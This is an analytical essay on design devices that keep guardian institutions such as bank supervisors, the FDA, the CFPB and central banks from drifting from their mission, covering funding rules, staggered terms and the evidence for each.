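# Institutional design devices for keeping guardian bodies true to their mission

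## What drift is and how a device's effect can be measured

A guardian body is an institution whose job is to prevent a harm that is rare, delayed or easy to discount. Examples include nuclear regulators, bank supervisors, central banks and drug regulators. If states or developers made a standing agreement on advanced AI, the body that maintained it would be another. A guardian body drifts when a lasting gap opens between the job its founders gave it and what it does, and nobody entitled to change the mission has openly chosen the change. Legislators and reformers have tried to slow drift by adding devices, which are rules about a body's money, people, review or information. Eight devices recur across countries and fields, from protected funding to published deliberations.

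The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore oil drilling in the United States. Its department's internal watchdog had already reported improper contacts between agency staff and the oil industry when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The government then abolished and replaced the agency, which became a standard example of a regulator that serves the industry it oversees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a 2014 book on the subject, cite research by Christopher Carrigan that complicates this account. It found that voters and elected legislators also pushed the agency towards the industry, and that the legislators had given it potentially incompatible aims.

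Pipeline accidents had killed 60 people in five years when Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, asked whether the energy industry had taken control of the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. He thought this was possible but by no means the most likely explanation. The agency might have lacked money, competent staff, or the legal power to pursue violators. The weak point might have been state regulators, who oversee pipelines that stay within one state. Or nothing might have been wrong, and the country tolerates an occasional explosion because preventing every one would cost too much. Each of these explanations fits the same poor record, but they call for different remedies.

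Both cases involve the same arrangement of three parties. A principal (a legislature, a president, a group of member states, a company board) appoints, funds or instructs the guardian body. The guardian oversees a third party, usually firms. These firms know more about their own business than the guardian does, and they can lobby both the guardian and the principal.

### Four sources of drift

The most studied form of drift is capture, in which a body moves towards the interests of those it oversees. Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010) describes four routes to capture. First, firms can afford to watch every decision and challenge the ones they dislike, and agencies prefer to stay out of court. Second, firms pay for campaigns and lobbying, which gives them influence over the legislators who oversee the agency. Third, agency heads often expect to work in the industry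 afterwards and do not want to make enemies there. Fourth, firms hold information that the agency needs in order to regulate. Regulators can be captured in these ways without acting in bad faith. James Kwak, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who have absorbed the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda.

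Principals also exert pressure, typically for short-term gains. Governments press central banks for policies that cause inflation later. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats from Congress to cut the agency's budget if it regulated aggressively. Such pressure may start with the industry, but it need not. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, in a study of US mine-safety enforcement that Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that political appointees measurably affected what the regulator did, beyond the influence of the mining companies.

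A shortage of money or skill can produce the same leniency even when nobody is pressing for it. An inspectorate with too few inspectors visits fewer sites, and one without specialists accepts the company's engineering claims. These causes are hard to separate from political pressure because, as Bagley warns, a small budget may itself be the result of lobbying in the legislature.

Fading attention is another source of drift. After years without an accident, the public forgets the danger, the principal has other business, and the body's own staff may come to treat the disaster as theoretical. There is less direct evidence for this source than for the others. Gordon and Hafer found that public attention to mine safety, together with changes in political leadership, shaped enforcement. This suggests that enforcement would weaken over a long period without accidents, but they did not measure a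 slow decline.

The eight devices act on different sources, and several act on more than one.

| Device | How it works | Source of drift it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Protected funding | Income comes from a compulsory levy on the industry or from the body's own earnings, outside the yearly budget vote | Pressure from principals; shortage of money |
| Fixed, staggered terms and protection from removal | Members' terms end in different years, and the principal can dismiss them only for stated reasons | Pressure from principals |
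| Cooling-off periods | Officials may not take certain jobs, make certain contacts or handle certain cases for a set time | Pressure from the overseen |
| External peer review | Outsiders who do the same work elsewhere examine the body on a schedule | Shortage of skill; fading attention |
| Sunset clause | The body or power ends on a set date unless the principal renews it | Fading attention |
| Inspector general | A watchdog inside the agency audits and investigates it, and reports to someone outside as well | Pressure from the overseen; fading attention |
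| Adversarial unit | A team inside the body attacks its conclusions or tests its defences | Fading attention; assumptions borrowed from the overseen |
| Published deliberations | Minutes, votes and dissents become public | Pressure from principals and from the overseen |

A device that blocks one source of drift can open another. Protecting an agency's head from dismissal by the president may only increase Congress's hold on the agency. A levy on industry frees a guardian body from the legislature's budget vote but makes it dependent on the industry's payments. Some writers fear that this dependence invites capture, but Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments organise regulators, found relatively little empirical evidence on whether it does.

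### Independence on paper and in practice

American lawyers have traditionally defined an independent agency by for-cause protection alone, which means the president may remove the agency's head only for reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Barkow argues that this protection helps but is far from enough when organised interests are all on one side of an issue. Protected officials usually resign anyway when a president asks them to, and the average presidential appointee leaves after about two years. On commissions with staggered terms, presidents who took over from the other party have, since the 1920s, typically gained a majority for their party within thirteen or fourteen months, though Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about twenty. Many presidents can also demote a commission's chair at once, and the chair often controls staff and the daily agenda.

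She looks instead at the other factors that determine whether an agency can resist pressure: its source of funds, the qualifications its officials must have and the jobs they may take afterwards, its relations with other federal agencies and with the states, and political tools such as the ability to publish information that embarrasses powerful people. She also sees a use for dividing seats between the parties, beyond balance itself, because a minority-party member is likely to dissent when the agency goes too far in one direction, which alerts Congress and the public. Her argument rests mainly on institutional logic and case histories, so it is better at identifying how pressure reaches an agency than at estimating how much any one rule reduces it. Bagley, replying to her, accepted the list but noted that it leaves the industry's incentive to capture the agency unchanged.

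A statute is a poor measure of how a body operates. Carrigan and Poole point out that researchers studying central banks can instead observe how much of its government's debt a bank finances, which shows whether the government can pressure it, and then compare inflation as an outcome. Most regulators offer no comparable measure. In *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Faisal Naru and William Below of the OECD describe a survey of 48 regulators about their daily practice. They report that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body. A study based only on legal provisions would rank those two in the wrong order.

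### What would prove capture

To call drift capture is to make a claim about its cause, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a high bar for that claim. On their definition, capture repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

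- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Evidence of motive or benefit does not meet the standard. Nearly every industry has a motive, and almost any regulation leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them.

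Much of the famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, not evidence of what the commission later did. Another standard example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, supposedly as a favour to existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign of improper influence by broadcasters. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

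Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard for diagnosing capture will miss some real cases, but they think finding capture where there is none is a far more common error. Judging a device doesn't require meeting all of that standard. A device works if it narrows the gap between mission and conduct, whatever caused the gap, so a researcher can measure leniency (acting less strictly than the rules and the evidence call for) without establishing what the industry intended. The researcher still needs a benchmark, some account of what a faithful body would have done, to tell a lenient decision from a sensible one.

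Moss and Carpenter also argue that capture comes in degrees. Capture is weak when a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss that capture causes, stay above some cutoff, so the regulation is still worth having. Below the cutoff, capture is strong, and the public would do better with no regulation or with a new agency. They suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, adding a device makes more sense than abolition for most guardian bodies.

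### Outcomes, behaviour and output

Evidence about a device's effect comes in three grades. Outcomes are the harms the guardian is meant to prevent, such as bank failures, reactor accidents and drugs withdrawn after approval. Behaviour is how the guardian treats those it oversees, including the ratings it gives, the violations it cites and the penalties it imposes. Output is what the device itself produces, such as reports, reviews and published minutes. Output shows only that the device is running, because a watchdog can issue a hundred reports a year to an agency that ignores them.

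For the worst harms, there are too few outcomes to settle most arguments about a device's effect. Suppose a body faces the same chance p of a disaster every year, independently of other years. The chance of n years in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is the value of p at which this chance equals 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n. After 30 years without a disaster, the yearly risk could still be about 10%, or one disaster a decade on average. Bringing the bound down to 1% a year takes about 300 years without a disaster.

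Comparing bodies with and without a device is harder still. If a device halves the yearly risk of failure from 2% to 1%, the chance of thirty years without a failure rises from 55% to 74%. Observing such a run should multiply the odds that the device works by only about 1.4, which is too little to convince someone who started out doubtful. Pooling bodies helps if they are alike and fail independently, since thirty of them observed for ten years provide 300 years of experience. But the formula also assumes a constant risk, and drift raises the risk over time, so early years without a failure are weak evidence about how a body will fare later.

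So most of the usable evidence concerns behaviour. It needs careful reading, because penalties can fall either when inspectors become more lenient or when firms start to comply. The better studies control for the firm's conduct or check whether lenient ratings were followed by more failures.

### Research designs that isolate a device

Comparing bodies that have a device with bodies that lack it is usually misleading, because legislators adopt devices where they already fear drift. For example, studies that Barkow reviews, one of them covering US agencies created between 1947 and 1990, found that Congress chose independent agencies more often when the other party held the presidency. Agencies with for-cause protection therefore tend to be those created during political conflict, and that conflict might explain a difference in their later conduct. Scandals cause a related problem. If a legislature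 adds an inspector general after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably look better with or without one.

Any design has to address Bagley's question of whether the agency would have done its duty more zealously without the pressure. Nobody can observe the same agency with and without it at the same time, but researchers have found four ways to approximate that comparison.

When two authorities take turns examining the same firm on a timetable fixed in advance, the examiner changes while the firm stays the same. If ratings become harsher every time one authority takes over, the difference comes from the examiners. A study of American banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn uses this design. The design measures the difference in strictness well, but by itself it cannot show which examiner is right.

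Some rules bind only officials who earn more than a certain amount, such as the US federal limits on lobbying one's former agency. People just above and just below the threshold do similar work, so a difference in their conduct probably comes from the rule. The comparison is weaker if officials can choose their side of the threshold, for example by turning down a raise, though a cluster of salaries just below it would itself suggest that the rule matters to them. The results apply to officials near the threshold and may not hold for the head of the agency.

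When states or countries adopt the same device at different times, those that have not yet adopted it show what would have happened without it. If a measure of leniency falls by eight points in the adopting states and by five elsewhere over the same years, the estimated effect is a three-point drop. This estimate holds only if leniency would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and that assumption fails if a scandal prompted the adoption.

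Researchers can compare a body's conduct before and after a device starts or stops operating, for example when a watchdog's post falls vacant or a review programme loses its budget. Comparing a body with itself removes many of the differences that exist between bodies, but the device's effect is still mixed with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The comparison is most convincing when the device started or stopped for reasons unrelated to the body's performance, and when restoring the device also brings back the earlier behaviour.

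## Protected funding: levies, fees and own income

When Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress could threaten its budget because it voted on that budget every year. Protected funding replaces the annual vote with a rule that lasts until the legislature changes it. How much freedom this gives a guardian body depends on who pays, who sets the amount, who can withhold the money, and whether a payer can leave.

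### Six sources of income

| Source | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who can withhold it | Can a payer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Taxpayers | The legislature, every year | The legislature | No |
| Multi-year grant | Taxpayers or member states | The legislature or member states, every few years | The same parties, at renewal | Member states often can |
| Compulsory levy | All overseen firms | Statute, or the body itself up to a cap | Nobody lawfully, short of a change in the law | Only if firms can choose another supervisor |
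| Fee per application | Firms that want a licence or approval | Statute, or a schedule negotiated with firms | Firms, by not applying | Yes, by giving up the market |
| Investment or operating income | Borrowers and others who do business with the body | Markets | Nobody directly, though losses can wipe it out | Not in the usual sense |
| Endowment | A founder, once | The founder, then the rate of return | Nobody after the gift | No |

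An annual appropriation keeps a body answerable to elected legislators, but also gives them a way to put pressure on it. A multi-year grant limits budget negotiations to renewal years. If a body charges a fee per application, its income depends on the number of applicants. When the fee is due whatever the decision, a refusal doesn't immediately reduce the body's income, but a reputation for refusals may deter future applicants.

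An endowment gives the most complete protection, but it is expensive. A body that earns 4% after inflation needs $1.25 billion at the start to spend $50 million a year without using up its capital. The endowment also cannot grow to match the body's workload if the industry it oversees doubles in size. Levies are therefore the usual way to avoid depending on a yearly budget vote.

### When a payer can leave

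Suppose a supervisor needs $100 million a year and raises it from five firms. One pays $40 million and the other four pay $15 million each. The large firm is free to transfer to a rival supervisor. Examiners find that its controls are poor, but a harsh rating would raise its chance of leaving from 5% to 30%. The expected cost of that rating is 25% of $40 million, or $10 million, which is a tenth of the supervisor's budget. The same increase in a small firm's chance of leaving would cost $3.75 million. In general, the expected cost of being strict with a firm is F × Δq, where F is the firm's yearly payment and Δq is the resulting increase in its chance of leaving.

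A departure would also raise the other firms' bills. If the supervisor saves $10 million on examinations when the large firm leaves, the remaining four must cover $90 million. Each would owe $22.5 million, 50% more than before, which would give it a reason to consider moving to the rival too.

If there is no rival and the levy stays the same, the large firm still pays 40%, but Δq is zero, so a harsh rating loses the supervisor no revenue. Closing the firm would still lose it $40 million, just as if the firm had left. The legislature can prevent that loss by fixing the total first and dividing it among the remaining firms, which have no rival to move to. A payer that cannot leave may still bargain if the rate is negotiable, so a levy makes a body dependent on its payers only where they can leave or bargain.

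Unlike the owners of American nuclear plants, American banks can choose their main supervisor. Since 1863 they have been able to do so by taking either a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or a state charter. Of the four federal banking agencies, only the OCC gets almost all its money from fees on the companies it examines, according to *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, an opinion piece in American Banker. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, acknowledges that these fees have spared the OCC the chronic shortage of money at other regulators, but argues that they also give the OCC a financial interest in attracting banks to national charters.

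This is an argument about motive, which by Carpenter and Moss's standard does not prove capture. A supervisor's fee schedule offers a way to test whether fees also affect supervision, and *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) brought evidence on this from banking. Supervisors commonly charge by a bank's assets, at a rate that falls in steps as the bank grows. Two banks of nearly equal size can therefore bring the supervisor different fees for each extra dollar of assets. If supervision changes at the steps and nothing else does, the fee is the likely cause. This comparison tells us most about banks near a step, and less about a very large bank that supplies a large share of the supervisor's budget.

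The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had such a payer. It was funded by fees from the thrifts it oversaw, which are savings banks that lend mainly for housing. A US Senate investigation found that the largest, Washington Mutual, supplied roughly 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue in the years before the financial crisis. Lenders could also switch regulators, as the big mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved from the OCC to the OTS in 2007. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The study *Inconsistent Regulators* cites a congressional finding that the failure was largely due to delayed corrective action, caused by inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

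Congress abolished the OTS with effect from July 2011 and transferred its banks to the OCC and the FDIC. The OTS had supervised about a tenth of American deposit-taking institutions, which held 8.5% of deposits. All of its thrifts had to move, whether sound or weak, so researchers could observe the same banks under new examiners. After the transfer, former OTS banks became more likely to recognise losses on their loans. Examiners press banks to do this when loans are troubled, so the change in behaviour is evidence that the new supervisors were stricter.

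The timing weakens the test, because the transfer followed a crisis centred on the mortgage market, where thrifts did most of their lending, and researchers have to control for that. The result also doesn't show that fees are harmful in themselves, since fees funded the OCC too. If funding explains part of the difference, the more likely reason is that the OTS was small, depended heavily on a few fee payers, and competed with other supervisors for them.

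### Drug user fees and the deadlines attached to them

A drug company that wants to sell in the United States has no rival regulator to choose, so the exit problem hardly arises at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but bargaining does. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the agency money for more reviewers, and companies and patient groups got faster decisions in return. Under the act's review goals, by 1997 the FDA was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. A 1997 law cut the standard goal in stages, to ten months by 2002.

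The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. According to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), the threat behind the goals was that Congress would not renew the programme if the FDA missed them, and the agency would lose the money that paid for its reviewers.

The goals also gave the FDA a strong reason to finish a 12-month review in the eleventh month, when the application would still count as on time, but no reason to hurry in the thirteenth, when it had already missed the goal. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expected approvals to pile up just before the deadline and thin out just after it.

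To test this, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in each month of its review, if it had not already done so. They compared each month's chance with the first month's, controlling for characteristics of the drugs, and compared the pattern before and after the fee law. Approvals did cluster before the deadlines. They then tracked safety withdrawals, label changes and similar events after approval. Drugs approved just before a deadline had substantially different histories from those approved after it or very early in the review.

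In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before the deadlines had more safety problems later. The FDA disagreed and immediately prepared a rebuttal, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* In 2005, Janet Woodcock, the agency's acting commissioner for operations, had told a Senate committee that the goals emphasized timeliness without compromising the agency's commitment to safety and effectiveness. The journal later published a correction to the 2008 article. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors again linked approvals just before a deadline with more withdrawals and severe safety warnings.

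These comparisons are observational, and reviewers may choose which applications to finish before the deadline, so the drugs on either side of it may differ in ways that affect safety. The 2007 paper matched each drug with similar ones to reduce this problem, but matching can only correct for differences that researchers can record. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so a few misclassified drugs can change an estimate noticeably. The evidence that approvals pile up is firmer than the evidence of extra safety problems.

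Neither result is evidence against fees themselves. Drugs approved just before and just after a deadline came under the same fee law, so the comparison holds fees roughly constant and measures the effect of the deadline. Congress could impose the same deadlines on a tax-funded agency, and one would expect the same rush. The fees may have had the opposite effect, since extra reviewers allow more careful work in the same number of months. Staff at the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, but fees did not pay for all of that growth because the fee law came 11 years after the count starts.

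The fees did make the deadlines hard to ignore. Because the programme had to be renewed every five years, the agency's income came to depend on its promises about speed. The FDA would not have had a financial reason to finish in month eleven if the levy had carried no performance goals, or if Congress had enforced the goals in some other way. Speed is also easy to measure, while the harm from a hurried approval may take years to appear.

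### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: money its head would not request

After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect the customers of banks and other lenders. On paper, few guardian bodies have had better-protected funding. Each quarter the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must transfer the amount that the Bureau's director determines to be "reasonably necessary", up to a cap. The Bureau therefore doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress or on money from the industry. The Federal Reserve cannot withdraw from the arrangement and has no say in the amount.

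Opponents attacked the arrangement from the start. In January 2011 House Republicans introduced bills to change the Bureau's funding and replace its director with a five-member commission (*The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection*, 2011). The Supreme Court upheld the funding against a constitutional challenge in May 2024, by seven votes to two. The majority held that a law satisfies the Constitution's appropriations clause if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it.

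The protection failed because the Bureau receives money only when its director requests it, and the president appoints the director. Neither the bills nor the lawsuit had targeted this arrangement. Russell Vought, who became acting director in 2025 while also running the White House budget office, made no request for about 11 months, and the Bureau operated on its existing balances.

In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that there was no money for the Bureau to draw. By statute, the Bureau's transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Office read this as profit after interest expenses, and the Federal Reserve was losing money on that measure. On 30 December Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this reading and held that earnings meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in before expenses.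 The Bureau had warned her court that it could not guarantee to pay its bills after 31 December. Vought requested $145 million on 9 January but said he disagreed with the order, according to *Court Orders Trump Admin to Fund CFPB Watchdog* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* explains that two more federal judges have since reached the same conclusion. The later, Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled on 25 September 2026 in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia. She pointed out that the Office had deducted interest but no other expenses, and that its reading would make the Bureau's income depend on interest rates. She also held that the director has a duty to request the money, and that by refusing, Vought had in effect taken over Congress's power to decide spending. The Legal 500's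 *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) calls her ruling the first in the dispute to rest on constitutional grounds.

A director who must request money can still choose how much to request. Vought requested $75.8 million for April to June 2026, and wrote to the Federal Reserve that even this sum did "not reflect the amount that I believe to be necessary". Mondaq's *Fed Transfers Funds To CFPB For Agency Operations* reports that the Bureau received $248.9 million in the last quarter of 2024 alone. Its requests for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, totaled $220.8 million.

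Congress also lowered the cap in a 2025 budget law, from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. That allowed at most $466.8 million for fiscal 2026, compared with about $862 million under the old percentage. Congress is entitled to shrink an agency and did so openly, so the lower cap isn't drift. Vought's refusal to request the money is much closer to drift, because it left the Bureau's legal duties unchanged but took away the means to perform them.

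The courts restored the money, but much of the work stopped anyway. Between January 2025 and July 2026 staff numbers fell from 1,748 to 1,069, and the Bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations, according to a report by Congress's audit office quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory* notes that the Bureau's own account for July 2025 to June 2026 lists a single new public enforcement action. The leadership defends the change as a turn towards cases with identifiable victims and clear legal authority, and administration officials have accused the old Bureau of politicised enforcement. Even if some of that criticism is fair, so little enforcement is hard to reconcile with a statute that Congress has not repealed.

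By late 2026 the Bureau's funding mechanism was legally intact, with the lower cap. According to Mondaq's account of the Oregon ruling, the Bureau has appealed none of the three decisions, and Judge Jackson's alone would prevent any director from using the Office's reading to stop requesting funds. A dispute over staff continues. In June an appeals court kept in force an order against dismissing nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). It left a trial judge to review a plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff.

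Vought has left the post, and Mark Paoletta took over as caretaker. Williams (2026) reports in *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking* that the committee advanced Johnson, the president's nominee for director, on a party-line vote in September.

Congress is considering two opposing bills. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill in June to restore the Bureau's funding in full and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In September a House committee voted 28 to 21 for a bill to fund the Bureau through annual appropriations. According to Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill*, it would also stop the Bureau from carrying unused money into the next year and let the largest banks choose another agency as their examiner. Democrats won both chambers in the November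 elections, so the House bill is unlikely to pass once the new Congress sits in January 2027. The Senate bill would still need the president's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

### Conditions for a protected budget

The CFPB's founding statute protected its funding but relied on the director to request it. A safer statute would make the transfer automatic, so that the bureau received money even if the director did nothing. The Federal Reserve could pay the previous year's amount, adjusted for inflation, in quarterly instalments unless the director published reasons for a different figure, which could not fall below a set minimum. The Federal Reserve's losses also allowed the Office of Legal Counsel to argue that there were no earnings from which to fund the bureau. An unambiguous claim to a fixed share of the Federal Reserve's gross revenue would have prevented that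 argument.

A reserve keeps a body running while somebody enforces the duty to fund it. The CFPB's balances lasted just long enough, as the ruling that restored its funding came one day before the date after which it could not promise to pay its bills. Its employees' union, a non-profit organisation and a group of states all sued, and without plaintiffs whom the courts would hear, the duty to fund the Bureau would have had little force. A reserve should therefore last at least as long as a lawsuit, which was about a year for the CFPB. The House bill would prevent the Bureau from building such a reserve.

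If firms fund the body, the law must set what they owe without needing their agreement, and they must not be able to switch to another supervisor. An AI developer that could move its work to a country outside the scheme would be in the same position as the large bank in the example. Periodic renewal is acceptable if legislators judge the body on its whole mission, but dangerous if it depends on a few targets the payers care about, as the FDA's deadlines show.

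There is also a respectable case for weaker protection. A body whose income nobody can reduce is hard to correct when it makes mistakes, and a secure budget keeps it running even if the industry has already captured it. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) describes reforms in which Jason Brown and David Silberman, two former CFPB officials, seek a compromise. They want successive administrations to be able to pursue different policies without dismantling and rebuilding the Bureau each time. A multi-year budget with a floor would fit that aim, because the legislature could still change course but could not suddenly cut off the agency's funding.

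No funding rule can make a director spend the money on the mission. The value of protected funding therefore depends on the rules about who runs the body and who can dismiss them.

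## Fixed, staggered terms and protection from removal

Congress gave the director of the CFPB a five-year term and protection from dismissal except for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. Since then, a president who dislikes the Bureau's work has been able to replace the director with one who does not request its funding.

Legislators who want to prevent this usually combine three rules: a fixed term, staggering and for-cause protection. Each is weak without the others.

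A fixed term without protection from removal only limits how long an official can serve. The majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court case that ended for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and probably at most other American regulators, cited an early example. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a fixed number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The Comptroller would have depended on the Senate for each new term, and the president could have removed him at any time.

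Staggered terms are weak without protection from removal, because a president who can dismiss members need not wait for their terms to end. With protection but no fixed term, an official who avoids misconduct could stay for life, whatever the quality of their work. If a board has fixed terms and protection but all the terms end together, one president chooses the whole board, and the next must keep it until those terms expire. Under any of these arrangements, short, renewable terms give members who want reappointment a reason to please whoever grants it.

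### The arithmetic of staggering

Suppose a board has n seats with T-year terms that expire at even intervals, so a seat opens every T/n years. A new president who wants to appoint a majority of m seats must wait for m openings, which takes up to m × T/n years. If a seat opens on the president's first day, the wait is one interval shorter.

| Body | Seats | Term | A seat opens every | Replacing a majority takes up to | The same, if members leave halfway through their terms |
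|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 1.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Single director, as at the CFPB | 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

If members serve out their terms, a president needs two full terms to appoint most of the Federal Reserve Board and slightly more than one to appoint most of the FTC. A single director can stay in office longer than an FTC majority lasts, but the agency's whole leadership changes when that director's term ends.

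These waits shrink when members leave early. If members serve s years on average instead of T, a seat opens about every s/n years. If Federal Reserve governors left after an average of seven years, a seat would open about once a year, and a president could replace a majority in one four-year term.

Simultaneous resignations do even more damage. If r members resign when a new president takes office, the remaining wait is at most (m − r) × T/n years. Two resignations cut this maximum from eight years to four at the Federal Reserve, and from 4.2 years to 1.4 at the FTC. A for-cause rule does not prevent this, because it only limits the president's power to remove members.

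### How soon presidents gained control

A president may not need to appoint most of a commission's members to give their party a majority. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five members may come from one party, so a president who takes over from the other party typically inherits two members from their own party and three from the other. Replacing one of those three with a member of the president's party is enough to change the majority.

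In *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, Devins and Lewis (2008) collected appointment records for twelve regulatory commissions, from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's, to find out how long presidents took to gain a majority for their party. They had expected turnover to be so high that the statutory limits hardly constrained presidents. On average, presidents gained a party majority after nine or ten months. Those who succeeded a member of their own party needed only one or two months, while those who succeeded a member of the other party needed thirteen or fourteen. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint an absolute majority of the members.

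After a change of party, a president gained control in a little over a year, rather than the 4.2 years that the FTC's terms would allow. Resignations explain part of the difference. Commissions had an average of 0.76 vacant seats when the White House changed parties, compared with 0.39 when it did not.

Most of those additional vacancies were in seats that the new president's own party had held, so filling them did not increase the party's share. Devins and Lewis found that outgoing presidents usually gave the longest-lasting appointments to members of their own party. Members of the opposing party also stayed longer, leaving about four and a half months before their terms ended, compared with eleven months for members of the president's party. Some stayed past the end of their terms, until the Senate confirmed a successor.

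The Nuclear Regulatory Commission under Jimmy Carter was the only commission in the study on which a president never gained a party majority. Devins and Lewis left out the Federal Reserve Board, which would have added two cases, under John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. The Board's longer terms may explain this, but there are too few cases to show that.

Control has also changed since about 1980, as the parties have moved apart. Opposition senators now delay nominations until the president agrees to appoint genuine members of their party, so presidents take longer to win a majority, as Clinton and the younger Bush did. But that majority is more dependable once they have it, because commissioners from the president's party are less likely to disagree with the White House. A device that depends on members voting independently of their party therefore weakens as party loyalty grows, even if the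 law stays the same.

The study gives a good estimate of the delay that protected terms create. It cannot show whether the delay reduced drift, because it measures who sat on the commissions and not how strictly they enforced the law.

### Central banks

Researchers can observe inflation every year in every country, so those who study central banks have far more outcomes to work with than those who study reactor accidents. The theory is also simple. If the government cannot dismiss a central bank governor, the governor is freer to refuse it cheap credit before an election.

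*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries over four decades. A law scored highest on tenure if it gave the governor more than eight years, and lowest if the term was under four years or at the appointer's discretion. The scores also covered the grounds for dismissal, control over policy, the bank's stated objectives and the limits on its lending to the government. To measure independence in practice, the paper counted how often each country changed its governor.

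In industrial countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence predicted little, but turnover was a much better predictor, with higher inflation where governors changed often. Argentina, the extreme case, changed its governor almost every year. These findings suggest that a long statutory term does little to protect a central bank's independence if the governor leaves whenever the government does.

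High turnover might also result from inflation, since governments dismiss governors who fail to control it. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan (2008) tested this in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, using records of governors in 137 countries, and found that inflation did raise the chance that a governor would be replaced. Once they allowed for this, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries, which weakens the main evidence from the developing world.

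The best-known result for rich countries comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), which compares 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and they did not have visibly slower growth or higher unemployment.

A public that hates inflation could produce the same pattern, because it would both vote for governments that keep prices stable and support an independent central bank. Adam Posen developed a version of this objection in the 1990s, in which the opposition to inflation comes from the financial sector, which also protects the bank politically. Data from sixteen countries whose laws largely stayed the same cannot separate these explanations. Under either explanation the legal protection might still help, but a country that copied the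 statute without the political support would probably gain less from it.

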